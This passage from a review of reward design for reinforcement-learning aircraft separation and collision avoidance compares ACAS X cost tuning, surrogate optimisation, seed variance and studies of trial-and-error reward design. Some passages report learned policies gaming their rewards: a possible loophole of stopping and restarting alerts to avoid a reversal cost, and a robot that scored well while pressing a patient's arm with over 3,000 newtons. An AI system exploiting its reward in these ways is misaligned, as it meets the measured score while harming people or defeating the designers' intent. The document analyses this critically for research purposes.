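The second experiment tested policies at traffic densities they had not trained on. The policy trained with 25 drones performed badly in heavy traffic. It had learned to slow its climb and wait for a gap, which works when the layers are nearly empty but fails when gaps are rare. A policy trained with 2,000 drones, far more than in any test, nearly always had fewer intrusions than policies trained at the test density. Groot and colleagues conclude that training should use harder traffic than the policy will face.

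Because the reward has only one term, a change in traffic cannot shift the balance between safety and efficiency within it. The benefit of heavy traffic must therefore come mainly from the learner's experience. More intrusions made the penalty less sparse, and more crowded encounters gave the learner more varied problems to practise on.

The advice may not hold if the reward also penalises delay or manoeuvres. A policy trained in heavy traffic could then score worse in light traffic than one trained there, because it would give way to aircraft that were never a threat. A reward that penalises only intrusions does not penalise this extra caution, but even under that reward, the policy trained at 2,000 drones lost some of its advantage at the two lowest densities, where its intrusions also became more severe.

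In Groot and colleagues' experiments, the policy's advantage over the geometric rule was clearer in total reward than in the number of intrusions. The reward penalises every step of an intrusion, so the policy learned to keep intrusions short as well as rare. They suggest that penalising each intrusion once might reduce the number further.

Simulated airspaces differ in route layout as well as density. *Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning* (Ribeiro, 2023) warns that its conclusions depend to some degree on the settings of the simulated airspace. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) tests this kind of dependence directly by changing the route layout.

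Aziz and Wei trained policies on two routes that cross at a random angle, then tested them on three layouts not used in training. Aircraft could change speed but not heading. The reward gave a bonus for flying near the desired speed when no conflict was predicted, a penalty that grew as a loss of separation approached, a further penalty inside the 5-mile minimum, and −100 for a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The policy network was a transformer, which compares all the nearby aircraft with one another, and had one, two or three layers. They trained each version with three seeds.

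The table shows how the one-layer version performed as traffic increased. The time in lost separation is the total for all pairs of aircraft in one run.

| Layout | Most aircraft at once | Time near desired speed | Time in lost separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crossing routes (training) | 5 or fewer | 84% | 119 s |
| Two crossing routes (training) | 11 or more | 49% | 4,060 s |
| Three routes merging | 5 or fewer | 83% | 0.5 s |
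| Three routes merging | 11 or more | 57% | 79 s |
| Merge followed by an intersection | 5 or fewer | 84% | 0 s |
| Merge followed by an intersection | 11 or more | 55% | 215 s |
| Random routes | 3 or fewer | 77% | 224 s |
| Random routes | 7 or more | 61% | 3,626 s |

The coefficients were the same in every row, but the balance of outcomes changed with traffic. In heavy traffic, aircraft spent much less time near their desired speed and still lost separation for longer. Some of this is unavoidable, since the number of aircraft pairs rises from 10 with five aircraft to 105 with fifteen. A planner who accepted the results for light traffic might not accept those for heavy traffic.

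The layouts with merging routes look much easier than the random ones, but much of the difference may come from faster aircraft catching up with slower ones rather than from the route structure. In both merging layouts, every aircraft had a desired speed of 110 knots. On the random routes, desired speeds ranged from 60 to 120 knots, as they did in training. The training layout had only two routes, yet it produced far more lost separation than either merging layout. To separate the effects of speed and route structure, Aziz and Wei would need to test the random routes with equal speeds, or the merging routes with mixed ones.

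Aziz and Wei print only one of their coefficients, the −100 for an NMAC. Their training results give a clue to another, the speed bonus. The average return of the one-layer version reached 83, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus earned at every step adds up to at most 100 times its size. Unless they rescaled the rewards, the maximum speed bonus was therefore at least 0.83 per step. Each step lasts one second, so the discounted penalty for an NMAC five minutes away is only about 5, roughly what an aircraft earns in six seconds at its desired speed. The penalties for predicted conflicts and lost separation must provide most of the incentive to act early, but their sizes are unknown.

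Changing the number of layers affected the outcome much as changing a coefficient might. Across the training layout and the three unseen layouts, the three-layer version flew near the desired speed 72% of the time, compared with 70% for the one-layer version, but had 0.037 NMACs per run instead of 0.002. Aziz and Wei suggest that deeper networks may concentrate too much on the frequent speed bonus or may need longer training. The second explanation seems more likely to be sufficient, because the three-layer version also had the lowest average return, at 75, and so was not just better at exploiting the reward.

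Testing whether a weight setting still works in different traffic would require repeating the South Austin sweep at several traffic densities and checking whether the learned behaviour still switches near 0.8. With ten weights, three densities and five training seeds, this would mean training 150 policies, compared with ten for the original sweep of separation against noise.

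## Automatic tuning of costs in a collision avoidance system

Retraining a policy at ten or twenty settings can show where its behaviour changes, but every extra coefficient multiplies the number of settings to try. Designers of collision avoidance systems have therefore used software to search for good costs, first for ACAS X and later for a neural network meant to do a similar job. The second search also showed how differently networks trained with identical costs can behave.

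### How ACAS X turns costs into instructions

ACAS X gives pilots advisories such as "climb" or "level off". Its designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations, the available advisories, the probability that each advisory leads to each new situation, and the costs of undesirable events. In the airliner version, a situation consists of the relative altitude, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the advisory already in force, and the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

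Dynamic programming finds the best advisory for every situation by working backwards from the moment the aircraft meet, when being at nearly the same altitude incurs the collision cost. For the moment before that, it averages the costs of the possible next situations under each advisory, adds the cost of the advisory itself, and keeps the advisory with the lowest total. Repeating this for earlier moments fills a table, which the aircraft carries on board.

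The costs can produce behaviour that looks odd at first. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the best choice just before some collisions is to give no advisory, because it is too late for a climb or descent to prevent them and an advisory would only add cost. When two level aircraft are at almost the same altitude, it is also better to wait until it is clearer which will end up above the other.

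The calculation has no random starting point, so the same model and costs always give the same table. If a designer changes only a cost and the advisories change, the new cost caused the difference.

### Why constant alerts are a failure

A system that constantly alerted pilots, well before every encounter, would in theory be perfectly safe, as a speaker quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation pointed out, but it would be useless. Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, explains that pilots who receive too many needless alerts may ignore a real one or hesitate before responding. A needless manoeuvre can also cause a collision.

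TCAS, the older system, has this problem in practice. It alerts so often when aircraft approach closely spaced parallel runways that pilots switch off its manoeuvre instructions and lose the protection they provide. Over six months in 2010 and 2011, these approaches accounted for 92.6% of the instructions recorded in the San Francisco area.

### Fifteen months of tuning

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the ACAS X team chose its costs. The main ones were for near mid-air collisions (NMACs), for starting or strengthening an alert, and for reversing one, such as telling a pilot to descend after telling them to climb. Ending an alert earned a small reward. The team tuned the costs in nine rounds over 15 months. In each round, they computed a new table, tested it on millions of simulated encounters and more than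 100,000 recorded ones, and adjusted the costs related to whatever had gone wrong.

The first table produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of a second one infinite, effectively banning it. By the last round, there were about two-thirds fewer reversals than with TCAS.

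Sometimes the team had to add a new term. The first three tables alerted less often than TCAS but issued more disruptive climb and descent advisories. The team then raised the general cost of alerting and added a cost that grew with the difference between the advised vertical rate and the current one. The final table issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS. It reduced total alerts by 59% according to the paper's summary table, although the text gives 50%.

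With ACAS X, the risk of an NMAC was 1.48% of the risk without any system, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. More than half of the remaining risk came from NMACs that ACAS X caused by moving aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. Penalising alerts can therefore improve safety as well as convenience, up to a point.

### A cheap model of an expensive test

Lepird (2015) reports in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software* that testing one set of costs takes about 20 minutes on 512 powerful computers. At that rate, a standard genetic algorithm testing 100 sets in each of 50 generations would take about ten weeks.

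Surrogate optimisation reduces the number of tests. The designer first tests a few widely spread settings and scores each one. The software fits a surface through the scores, which gives a predicted score for every untested setting and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. It then picks the setting with the greatest expected improvement, tests it, and fits the surface again. If lower scores are better, the formula is

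expected improvement = (b − m) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), where z = (b − m)/s

Here b is the best score so far, m is the predicted score and s is the uncertainty. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

Suppose the best score so far is 1.5, where lower is better. A setting with a predicted score of 1.4 and an uncertainty of 0.05 has an expected improvement of 0.10. One with a predicted score of 3 and an uncertainty of 3 has an expected improvement of 0.59, so the software tests it first. The second setting's predicted score is about twice as bad, but there is a reasonable chance that it is much better than anything tested so far.

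Smith used this method to tune ACAS X for parallel runways. He first checked which of eight settings mattered. One was the cost of telling a pilot to maintain a low vertical rate. Varying it from 0.01 to 1 had no measurable effect on collision risk or nuisance alerts.

Another setting, the height of the zone around an aircraft that the model treats as a collision, had an abrupt effect. With a height of 4 feet, the tuned system left 0.14% of the original NMACs and gave nuisance alerts in 13.3% of harmless encounters. At a nearby setting where the height rounds to zero, it left 45% of the NMACs, although nuisance alerts fell to 8.6%. Two other values also differed slightly, but the jump probably occurred because the collision cost applies in hardly any situations when the zone has almost no height. ACAS X has no training noise, so the jump must come from the settings.

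### Replacing the table with a network

A single table covering both vertical and horizontal manoeuvres would take up terabytes, so ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, has a separate table for each. A neural network could handle both together. Corteguera trained one in *Airborne collision avoidance with three-dimensional policy* (2020), but it performed worse than the tables. Cone, Owen and colleagues thought poorly chosen costs were part of the reason and set out to tune them in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022).

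Their learner is a DQN that chooses among nine actions, combining climb, descend or neither with left, right or neither. It has four costs:

- an NMAC
- an alert, whenever the system tells the aircraft to manoeuvre
- a reversal of direction
- ceasing an alert.

The last cost prevents the network from avoiding the reversal cost by stopping a left turn and ordering a right turn a moment later.

Cone and colleagues fixed the NMAC cost at 1 and let a surrogate optimiser propose values between 0 and 1 for the other three costs. For each proposal they trained three networks, which took six hours. They simulated each network on 50,000 encounters and gave the optimiser the best network's results. Only 544 of the first 50,000 encounters in their full collection would have ended in an NMAC without action, so to test safety they selected 25,000 encounters that would and 25,000 that would not.

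After 147 settings, they chose number 46. The table compares its best network with one trained on the original costs, and with ACAS Xu.

| | Original costs | Setting 46 | ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an alert | 0.01 | 0.0007 | – |
| Cost of a reversal | 0.05 | 0.0869 | – |
| Cost of ceasing an alert | 0.05 | 0.0130 | – |
| NMAC rate | 0.0062 | 0.0024 | 0.00098 |
| Alert rate | 0.160 | 0.216 | 0.195 |
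| Reversal rate | 0.0187 | 0.0047 | 0.0029 |

Tuning cut NMACs by 61% and reversals by 75%, but raised alerts by 35%. ACAS Xu still did better than the tuned system on all three measures, so a different balance between safety and alerts does not fully explain the remaining gap.

The rates cannot be simple shares of the 50,000 encounters. Half of the encounters needed some action to avoid an NMAC, so if the original network had alerted in only 16% of all encounters, at least 34% would have ended in one. Cone and colleagues may have reweighted the encounters to reflect how common they are, or counted alerts only in harmless ones. Comparisons between the systems still make sense.

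The new costs make an alert worthwhile for a much smaller reduction in NMAC risk. If the alert cost applies at every one-second step, as the paper's description suggests, a 20-second alert originally cost 0.25, including the cost of ending it, so it was worthwhile only if it cut the chance of an NMAC by more than 25 percentage points. At setting 46, the same alert costs 0.027, so a cut of more than 2.7 points is enough.

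The tuned costs may also have reopened the loophole of stopping an alert and restarting it in the opposite direction to avoid the cost of a reversal. Under the original costs, stopping and reversing had the same cost. At setting 46, the cost is 0.013 for stopping and 0.087 for reversing. Some of the drop in reversals could therefore come from the network stopping and restarting alerts instead of reversing them directly. Counting the alerts that stopped and restarted would settle this, but Cone and colleagues published only the three rates in the table.

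A lookahead function, which predicts conflicts and lets the aircraft act earlier, had about as much effect on safety as tuning the costs. Cone and colleagues left it out of the search to save time. When they restored it for the final test, the NMAC rate fell by 54% for the original network and by 60% for the tuned one.

### Same costs, different networks

Cone and colleagues trained three networks at each setting. The most important result is that, for many settings, the three behaved very differently. The table shows the five settings with the best scores. The NMAC rate is for the network they kept, run without lookahead.

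| Setting | Alert cost | Reversal cost | Ceasing cost | Alert rates of the three networks | NMAC rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.00070 | 0.0869 | 0.0130 | 0.27, 0.22, 0.19 | 0.0061 |
| 52 | 0.00001 | 0.6253 | 0.1018 | 0.19, 0.92, 0.32 | 0.0070 |
| 124 | 0.00010 | 0.6549 | 0.1034 | 0.42, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.0044 |
| 139 | 0.00072 | 0.0850 | 0.0138 | 0.17, 0.19, 0.18 | 0.0071 |
| 138 | 0.00069 | 0.0788 | 0.0126 | 0.22, 0.19, 0.21 | 0.0076 |

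At setting 52, one network had an alert rate of 0.19, almost the same as ACAS Xu's, while another alerted nearly five times as often. The two networks had the same costs, training method and amount of training, and differed only in their random initial values and the random choice of training examples.

The costs may explain why some settings are less stable than others. At setting 52, ending an alert costs as much as continuing it for about 7,500 steps, or roughly two hours. Alerting needlessly throughout a two-minute encounter costs less than 0.002. A network that always alerts therefore gets nearly the same return as one that alerts only when necessary, and small differences in training can determine which one results. At setting 46, ending an alert costs as much as continuing it for only 19 steps, so needless alerts are worth ending. This explanation is inferred from the costs, but it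 fits the general rule that learned behaviour can change sharply when different policies earn nearly the same return.

The training encounters may have made the problem worse. About 40% would have ended in an NMAC without action, far more than in real traffic. Cone and colleagues suspect that this made the networks too cautious, since many learned to alert in every encounter.

The optimiser also kept testing areas with unstable settings. Scores there varied widely, so the surrogate model was very uncertain and the expected improvement looked large. Much of the variation came from training, however, so more tests would not necessarily reveal a good setting.

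Cone and colleagues overrode some of the automatic tuner's choices, instead picking groups of settings near a promising one or spaced along a line between two that seemed good and stable. One of these lines ran from setting 50 to setting 52, and alert rates along it later turned out to range from 0.19 to 0.92.

Setting 96, on the same line, and the later setting 124 have the same three costs to about four significant figures, which makes them an accidental test of the procedure. Only setting 124 made the top five. Unless Cone and colleagues left out the duplicate, the same costs scored clearly worse the first time, even after the team had picked the best of three networks.

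### How much of a difference is noise?

Settings 46, 138 and 139 have similar costs. The alert cost at settings 138 and 139 differs from that at setting 46 by less than 3%, and the ceasing cost by at most about 6%. The reversal cost differs by 9% at setting 138 and 2% at setting 139. Yet the NMAC rate of the best network was 26% higher at setting 138 and 17% higher at setting 139 than at setting 46.

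These small changes in cost might have caused the differences, but training noise could easily have caused them too. At setting 46 alone, the alert rate ranged from 0.19 to 0.27, a spread of 0.08, while the average alert rates at settings 46 and 139 differed by only 0.05. Cone and colleagues did not publish the NMAC rates of the networks they rejected, so readers cannot tell how much safety varied at any one setting.

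They chose setting 46 because it had the lowest NMAC and reversal rates of the three, with an acceptable alert rate. The choice was sensible, but the evidence does not show that its costs are better than those of its neighbours. There is much stronger evidence that this group of settings is more stable than settings 52 and 124, and fairly strong evidence that it is better than the original costs, whose network had about twice the NMAC rate in the same tests.

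### What the best of three hides

Keeping the best network makes sense when the aim is to build a product. A developer can train several networks, test them all and install only the best. The installed network's behaviour does not change afterwards, so it does not matter how badly the others performed.

Judging each setting by the best of its three networks is a poor way to compare costs. If a setting produces a good network only half the time, the best of three will still be good in seven cases out of eight, so the setting will usually look reliable. Cone and colleagues partly corrected for this by comparing the three networks' alert rates afterwards and rejecting settings 52 and 124, whose rates varied too much. But the optimiser had already used the best results to decide where to search.

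The final comparison may also overstate the tuned network's advantage. It was the best of three networks at the best of 147 settings, and Cone and colleagues tested it on the same encounters they had used to choose it, so some of its advantage could be luck. They do not say whether the original network was also the best of three. A cut of 61% is probably too large to be all luck, but a fresh set of encounters would give a fairer estimate.

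More networks per setting would help, but simulating each network took two hours, and the software could only simulate one at a time. With ten networks per setting, 147 settings would take about four months instead of five weeks. It would be faster to search with a few networks per setting and then train many more at the best few settings.

### The tuner has weights too

An optimiser needs a single score, so someone has to decide how much each measure counts. Cone and colleagues divided each rate by the ACAS Xu rate to get a ratio R, and calculated

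score = 0.05 × S(NMACs) + 0.80 × S(alerts) + 0.15 × S(reversals), where S = (R² − 1)/2

A lower score is better, and matching ACAS Xu on everything gives 0.

Alerts have 16 times the weight of NMACs, but the measure furthest from its target can still dominate the score because the ratios are squared. At setting 46, the NMAC rate was still 6.2 times its target, while the alert rate was only 1.1 times its target. NMACs therefore contributed 0.92 of the total score of 1.49, and alerts contributed 0.10.

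Cone and colleagues chose these weights because many networks reduced NMACs by alerting almost all the time. With equal weights, a network that alerted in every encounter, with no NMACs or reversals, would score 3.9, much better than setting 46's 7.2. Equal weights would also rank setting 124 first among the five in the table, even though two of its three networks alerted practically every time.

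The researchers kept revising the weights during the search as they saw which networks scored well. This was easy because the software could recalculate all the old scores without new simulations. Their judgement of the results therefore helped define which result counted as best. The optimiser replaced three hand-chosen costs with three hand-chosen weights, although the weights are easier to discuss because they apply to measurable outcomes.

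Smith tested how much such weights matter by repeating his parallel-runway search with six different pairs of them. Without a collision avoidance system, his 100,000 encounters included 1,429 near mid-air collisions (NMACs).

| Weight on collision risk | Weight on nuisance alerts | NMACs remaining | Nuisance alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 2.5% | 1 | 17.0% |
| 95% | 5% | 2 | 12.9% |
| 92.5% | 7.5% | 3 | 13.1% |
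| 90% | 10% | 3 | 12.8% |
| 85% | 15% | 4 | 11.6% |
| 80% | 20% | 8 | 10.3% |

The weights clearly affect the result, but so does some randomness in the search. Raising the weight on nuisance alerts from 5% to 7.5% should not have produced more of them, but it did, because the search with 7.5% missed the better setting that the search with 5% had found. The differences in safety are also small in absolute terms, at a few encounters in 100,000.

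Lepird asked experts to compare pairs of designs and worked out the weights from their answers. In a small trial with two measures, he first guessed weights of 0.99 for NMACs and 0.01 for alerts, but the expert's choices implied 0.51 and 0.49. He later used the method with regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations to tune ACAS X on twelve measures. One measure's weight rose from 0.05 to 0.23. He published the weights but not the names of the measures, to avoid "putting our sponsor's priorities on public trial".

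### Work since 2022

Two of Cone's co-authors, Brittain and Alvarez, later studied separation over longer distances in *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*. That study used a single set of coefficients, so it did not continue the search for better costs.

*Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy*, a 2024 concept paper, returns to the idea of replacing the ACAS Xu tables. It proposes a learned policy that avoids dividing continuous quantities such as distance into coarse steps and can consider several intruders at once.

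Costs that work well for one encounter may not be enough for several at once. In *Towards Scalable Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspaces with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Roux, Perotto and Picard (2025) computed a table for one intruder, based on ACAS Xu, and tried six ways of applying it to more. With two aircraft, there were no near mid-air collisions in 50,000 simulations. With more than three, the method they attribute to the official ACAS Xu specification, which adds up the costs for all intruders, did worse than choosing turns at random. All the aircraft were flying towards the same area, which is much harder than normal traffic.

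For a learned replacement, Roux and colleagues suggest a penalty of 1 for a collision and 0.0001 for reversing or strengthening a turn, plus a reward of 0.00001 for flying straight. One collision would carry the same penalty as 10,000 reversals. At Cone and colleagues' setting 46, an NMAC carries the same penalty as about 12 reversals. Both systems are meant for drones, yet these ratios differ by a factor of nearly 900. The systems' behaviour could differ much less, since reversals also depend on the aircraft, the available turns and the other penalties.

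By 2025, the FAA had issued a standard for the airliner version of ACAS X, which looks up its advisories in a table. In a review of the field that year, Katz and colleagues described alternatives to the usual table, including deep reinforcement learning, as "often brittle" and in need of careful tuning.

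## How researchers choose and defend their settings

D2MAV-A's designers argued that the penalty for speed changes should be much smaller than the closeness offset because it was less important. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* lists both values in a table of "finalized hyperparameters", next to the learning rate and the number of parallel simulations, but gives no reason for choosing those exact values.

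The argument supports only an ordering of the coefficients, not specific values. Penalties of 0.001 and 0.0015 both satisfy that ordering, but the choice between them determines whether policy A or policy B is better in the invented example. The printed D2MAV-A values also satisfy it, even though they turn the closeness penalty into a bonus, probably because of a misprint.

### Other reasons for a setting

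Carvell and colleagues found their weights by trial and error, testing a range of configurations against the three criteria for the end-of-run bonus: exiting correctly, staying inside the sector and issuing few instructions. Most designers disclose less about how they chose their weights, and testing against these criteria ties the weights to outcomes that a controller would recognise.

None of the three criteria measures separation. Two aircraft could collide and still meet all three, so the criteria don't support the weight of 2.0 on the safety term. The policy trained with that weight also did poorly on the criterion of fewer than 30 instructions per aircraft. It averaged 81.2 instructions for two aircraft even after grouping, while the criterion allows at most 58.

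The same weights gave worse results when the list of actions changed. Carvell and colleagues trained a second avoidance policy that could choose turns of up to 90 degrees directly. It lost separation in nine of 100 test runs, compared with one for the policy with 10-degree turns, and averaged 126.3 instructions. More training might have narrowed the gap.

Researchers also commonly take settings from earlier papers. Carvell and colleagues based their training settings partly on Brittain and Wei's, and both groups used a discount factor of 0.99. But Carvell and colleagues used time steps half as long, so a future penalty loses half its weight over 7 minutes instead of 14. To keep the original horizon, they would have needed a discount factor of about 0.995, which would have made the end-of-run bonus count more than four times as much at the start of a run.

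Copying a coefficient from another study makes the two easier to compare if everything else stays the same, but that seldom happens. For example, D2MAV-A and AAM-Gym use the same penalty for speed changes but not for closeness.

Some designers justify their settings by operational priorities. Carvell and colleagues say their route penalty tolerates small deviations and rises sharply near the edge of the airway, 10 miles out, where an aircraft might stray into someone else's airspace. The priority is sensible, but the penalty their formula gives actually rises more slowly near the edge. Drifting from 1 mile to 2 adds 0.08 to the per-step penalty, while drifting from 9 miles to 10 adds only 0.04. A plot of the penalty against distance would have shown this before training.

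Murthy and colleagues appeal to operational priorities and public policy to justify the balance between noise, energy and separation. This suits a coefficient that represents a preference, since experiments can't determine how much noise a neighbourhood should tolerate. But policy alone can't determine a number such as their threshold of 0.8, which depends on how the reward terms are scaled. A city council could more easily set a limit on noise or losses of separation than choose that threshold, and leave the designers to find weights that meet the limit.

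Cone and colleagues tuned their costs towards the measured performance of ACAS Xu. This gave their settings a firmer basis, because anyone can check whether a new system matches an accepted one. But the method needs an accepted system that does the same job, and no automated system yet separates real airline traffic. Designers of a tactical policy would have to compare it with human controllers, whose balance between safety and delay varies with the sector and the traffic.

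Some researchers give no reason for their settings. Aziz and Wei, for example, leave coefficients out of their paper. Yarramreddy and colleagues do warn readers that their coefficients are untuned.

### The case for judging only the policy

These reasons are thin, but that may not matter much. The reward is a training tool, and an aircraft would carry only the finished network. If that network keeps aircraft apart with little delay and few instructions, on measures the designers chose separately from the reward, then the coefficients have served their purpose and may need no more theoretical justification than the learning rate does.

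This view has a respectable history. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces it to work by Singh, Lewis and Barto in 2009, which distinguished the reward an agent learns from and the *fitness* by which the designer judges the result. The designer's problem is then to find

R* = the reward R that maximises the expected value of F(A(R, M))

Here A is the learning procedure, M is the environment and F is the fitness of the trained policy. The formula does not require R to match anyone's values, so a strange coefficient is good if training with it produces a good policy.

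The formula also shows the limits of this defence. The best reward depends on A and M, so a setting that works with one algorithm in one simulator may fail with another. F is also an average over only the traffic that the designers simulated.

### Knox and colleagues on driving

The best-documented criticism of designing rewards by trial and error comes from research on cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. Knox and colleagues corresponded with the researchers to fill in missing information. All eight teams that described how they had designed their reward had tuned the weights or revised the terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

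Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward, most of them without training an agent. One check compares a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes with a car that stays parked. Everyone would prefer the parked car, but the crash scored higher under seven of the nine rewards for which the scores could be calculated.

Another check asks how much risk the reward accepts. The designer finds the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have equal expected scores:

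score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

All nine rewards allowed more crashes per kilometre than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. That comparison is unfair for one of the rewards because it came from a racing game, but that objection does not apply to the other eight.

The same check works for aircraft. Sharifi and colleagues' drones receive 0.1 for arriving and lose 1 for a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Ignoring discounting and the smaller penalties, flying scores better on average than staying on the ground as long as the chance of an NMAC is below 1 in 11 (about 9%), a risk no operator would accept. In the study's simulations, though, only about 2% of the drones had an NMAC, because avoiding one raises the score whatever the break-even point. The practitioners' defence is therefore fairly sound here, but it would fail if someone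 reused the reward to train a policy that also decides whether to take off.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. The first is tuning a shaping reward that the designer defines separately from the true objective, because shaping is part of the solution method and not of the problem definition. The second is when watching the trained policy changes the designer's understanding of what the task should measure. The ACAS X team's ban on second reversals arguably fits the second case, because it came from watching an early table at work. Adjusting a weight until one algorithm happens to score well teaches the designer much less.

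### How far a reward can fit one learner

Two years later, several of the same researchers tested this directly in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). They first surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward. They then built an experiment around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

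Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 versions of those four numbers and ranked the versions by how well the agents did at the real task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the versions again, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. With one reward, agents were well fed for about seven times as many steps at a discount factor of 0.8 as at 0.99.

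They also compared four learning algorithms, using 107 rewards written by people. Two of the algorithms were PPO and a variant of DQN, the two families that recur in work on aircraft separation. The rewards' ranking under PPO was unrelated to their ranking under the DQN variant (correlation −0.04).

These scores add up performance over the whole of training, so a reward that produces slow learning ranks low even if the final policy is excellent. An aircraft would use only the final policy, and the rankings might agree better if they compared final policies. A grid with food and water is also very different from a busy airspace sector. Still, the results give a reason to doubt comparisons of learning methods under a single reward. Brittain and colleagues found a 23-fold difference in NMACs between two versions of D2MAV-A, and part of that gap may have come from coefficients that happened to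 suit the better version.

In the second half of the study, 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Just over half submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid. Typically, they had rated how good each situation was and forgotten that rewards accumulate. One participant gave a small positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. It is easy to make the same mistake with the closeness penalties used in separation research.

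Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their reward, meaning that they had tried and discarded one that did better. This figure probably overstates the problem, because a discarded reward counted as better even if it led by only four steps in 200 and with only one of three standard algorithms, which might not be the one the participant used.

They advise defining two rewards, one that states the real objective and one that helps the algorithm learn. For aircraft, the first might count losses of separation, minutes of delay and instructions issued, with weights that the designers are prepared to defend. The second could add penalties for aircraft getting close to each other and other terms that speed up training. Designers could then adjust the second reward freely while judging every policy by the first.

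Later research has looked for ways to help the designer. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reports a study in which 11 practitioners chose between rewards for a modified version of the same grid, trying to match a domain expert's preferences. The assistance they received differed across three conditions, to test whether a numerical measure of agreement with the expert would help them choose. In air traffic control, the expert would be a controller, who can judge which of two simulated runs is better without knowing about discount factors.

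Other researchers use language models for the trial and error. The model writes a reward as computer code, checks how well the trained policy performs, and revises the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six such methods on simulated robots. Gains shrank after the first few rounds, probably because later rounds mainly adjusted coefficients. Only four of the 30 design choices the researchers tested clearly helped.

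High scores did not reliably mean good behaviour, either. On a set of tasks for humanoid robots, nine of 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the two researchers who watched the videos judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two raters are a small sample, but the finding about force does not depend on their judgement. These results are a problem for the view that separate measures are enough, because the measures can leave something out just as the reward can.

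### A sensitivity test on a space probe

*A physics-constrained deep reinforcement learning method for autonomous mission planning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact example of how to test a set of coefficients. The researchers trained a policy to plan the work of a probe orbiting Titan, Saturn's largest moon. Every minute, the probe observes a target, sends data to Earth or waits. The reward has coefficients of 100 for the value of an observation, 500 for the share of storage emptied by sending data, 100 for energy used, 25 for storage filled and 0.05 for waiting.

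The researchers raised and lowered each coefficient by 20%, changing the energy and storage coefficients together, and trained a new policy for each change. They then ran all nine policies through the same 20 simulated ten-day missions, with 50 targets a day, and scored them all with the original coefficients.

Without that last step, the scores would mean little. If observations bring in 1,000 points a day, raising their coefficient by 20% adds 200 points even if the probe behaves exactly as before. The rescored results show that the real differences between the policies were much smaller than that.

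| Change to the reward | Daily reward, rescored | Targets completed | Downlink ratio | Average peak storage use | Smallest energy margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,324.5 | 60.7% | 0.821 | 86% | 246 Wh |
| Observation −20% | 1,289.8 | 59.0% | 0.836 | 81% | 269 Wh |
| Observation +20% | 1,336.2 | 61.7% | 0.803 | 92% | 224 Wh |
| Sending data −20% | 1,328.7 | 61.1% | 0.769 | 93% | 235 Wh |
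| Sending data +20% | 1,316.8 | 59.8% | 0.861 | 77% | 244 Wh |
| Energy and storage −20% | 1,331.4 | 61.3% | 0.814 | 93% | 210 Wh |
| Energy and storage +20% | 1,297.6 | 59.5% | 0.829 | 80% | 304 Wh |
| Waiting −20% | 1,322.9 | 60.6% | 0.820 | 87% | 247 Wh |
| Waiting +20% | 1,321.7 | 60.8% | 0.817 | 86% | 240 Wh |

The total reward never changes by more than 2.6%, but the energy margin ranges from 15% below its original value to 24% above. Someone who checked only the total reward would therefore miss how much the coefficients affect the battery's energy margin.

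Three of the altered rewards produced policies that beat the original policy on the original reward. Training may not have found the best policy for that reward, or 20 missions may have been too few to rank such similar policies. The discount factor may also have contributed. Training used 0.99 with one-minute steps, which halves the weight of a reward 69 minutes away, but the daily total counts every minute equally.

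Chance in training could account for most of the small differences. Li, Wang and colleagues trained each setting once, with the same seed. Fixing the seed does not remove the noise, because two runs diverge as soon as a changed reward alters one update. In a separate test with 30 targets a day, they trained the original setting with five seeds, and the standard deviation of the total reward was 0.8%. Only the two drops of 2% or more stand out against that variation. The shifts in energy and storage are easier to believe, since most are in the direction one would expect from the change in reward.

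A separation study could copy this procedure, but 20% is a narrow range. In the example of policies A and B, the best policy switches when the speed-change penalty reaches 0.00133. A test from 0.0008 to 0.0012 would miss the switch and make the setting look robust. It would be more informative to halve and double each coefficient, then try a tenth and ten times its value. The probe also used a filter that blocked any action that would break the modelled energy or storage limits, whatever the coefficients. Most separation policies lack such a safeguard.

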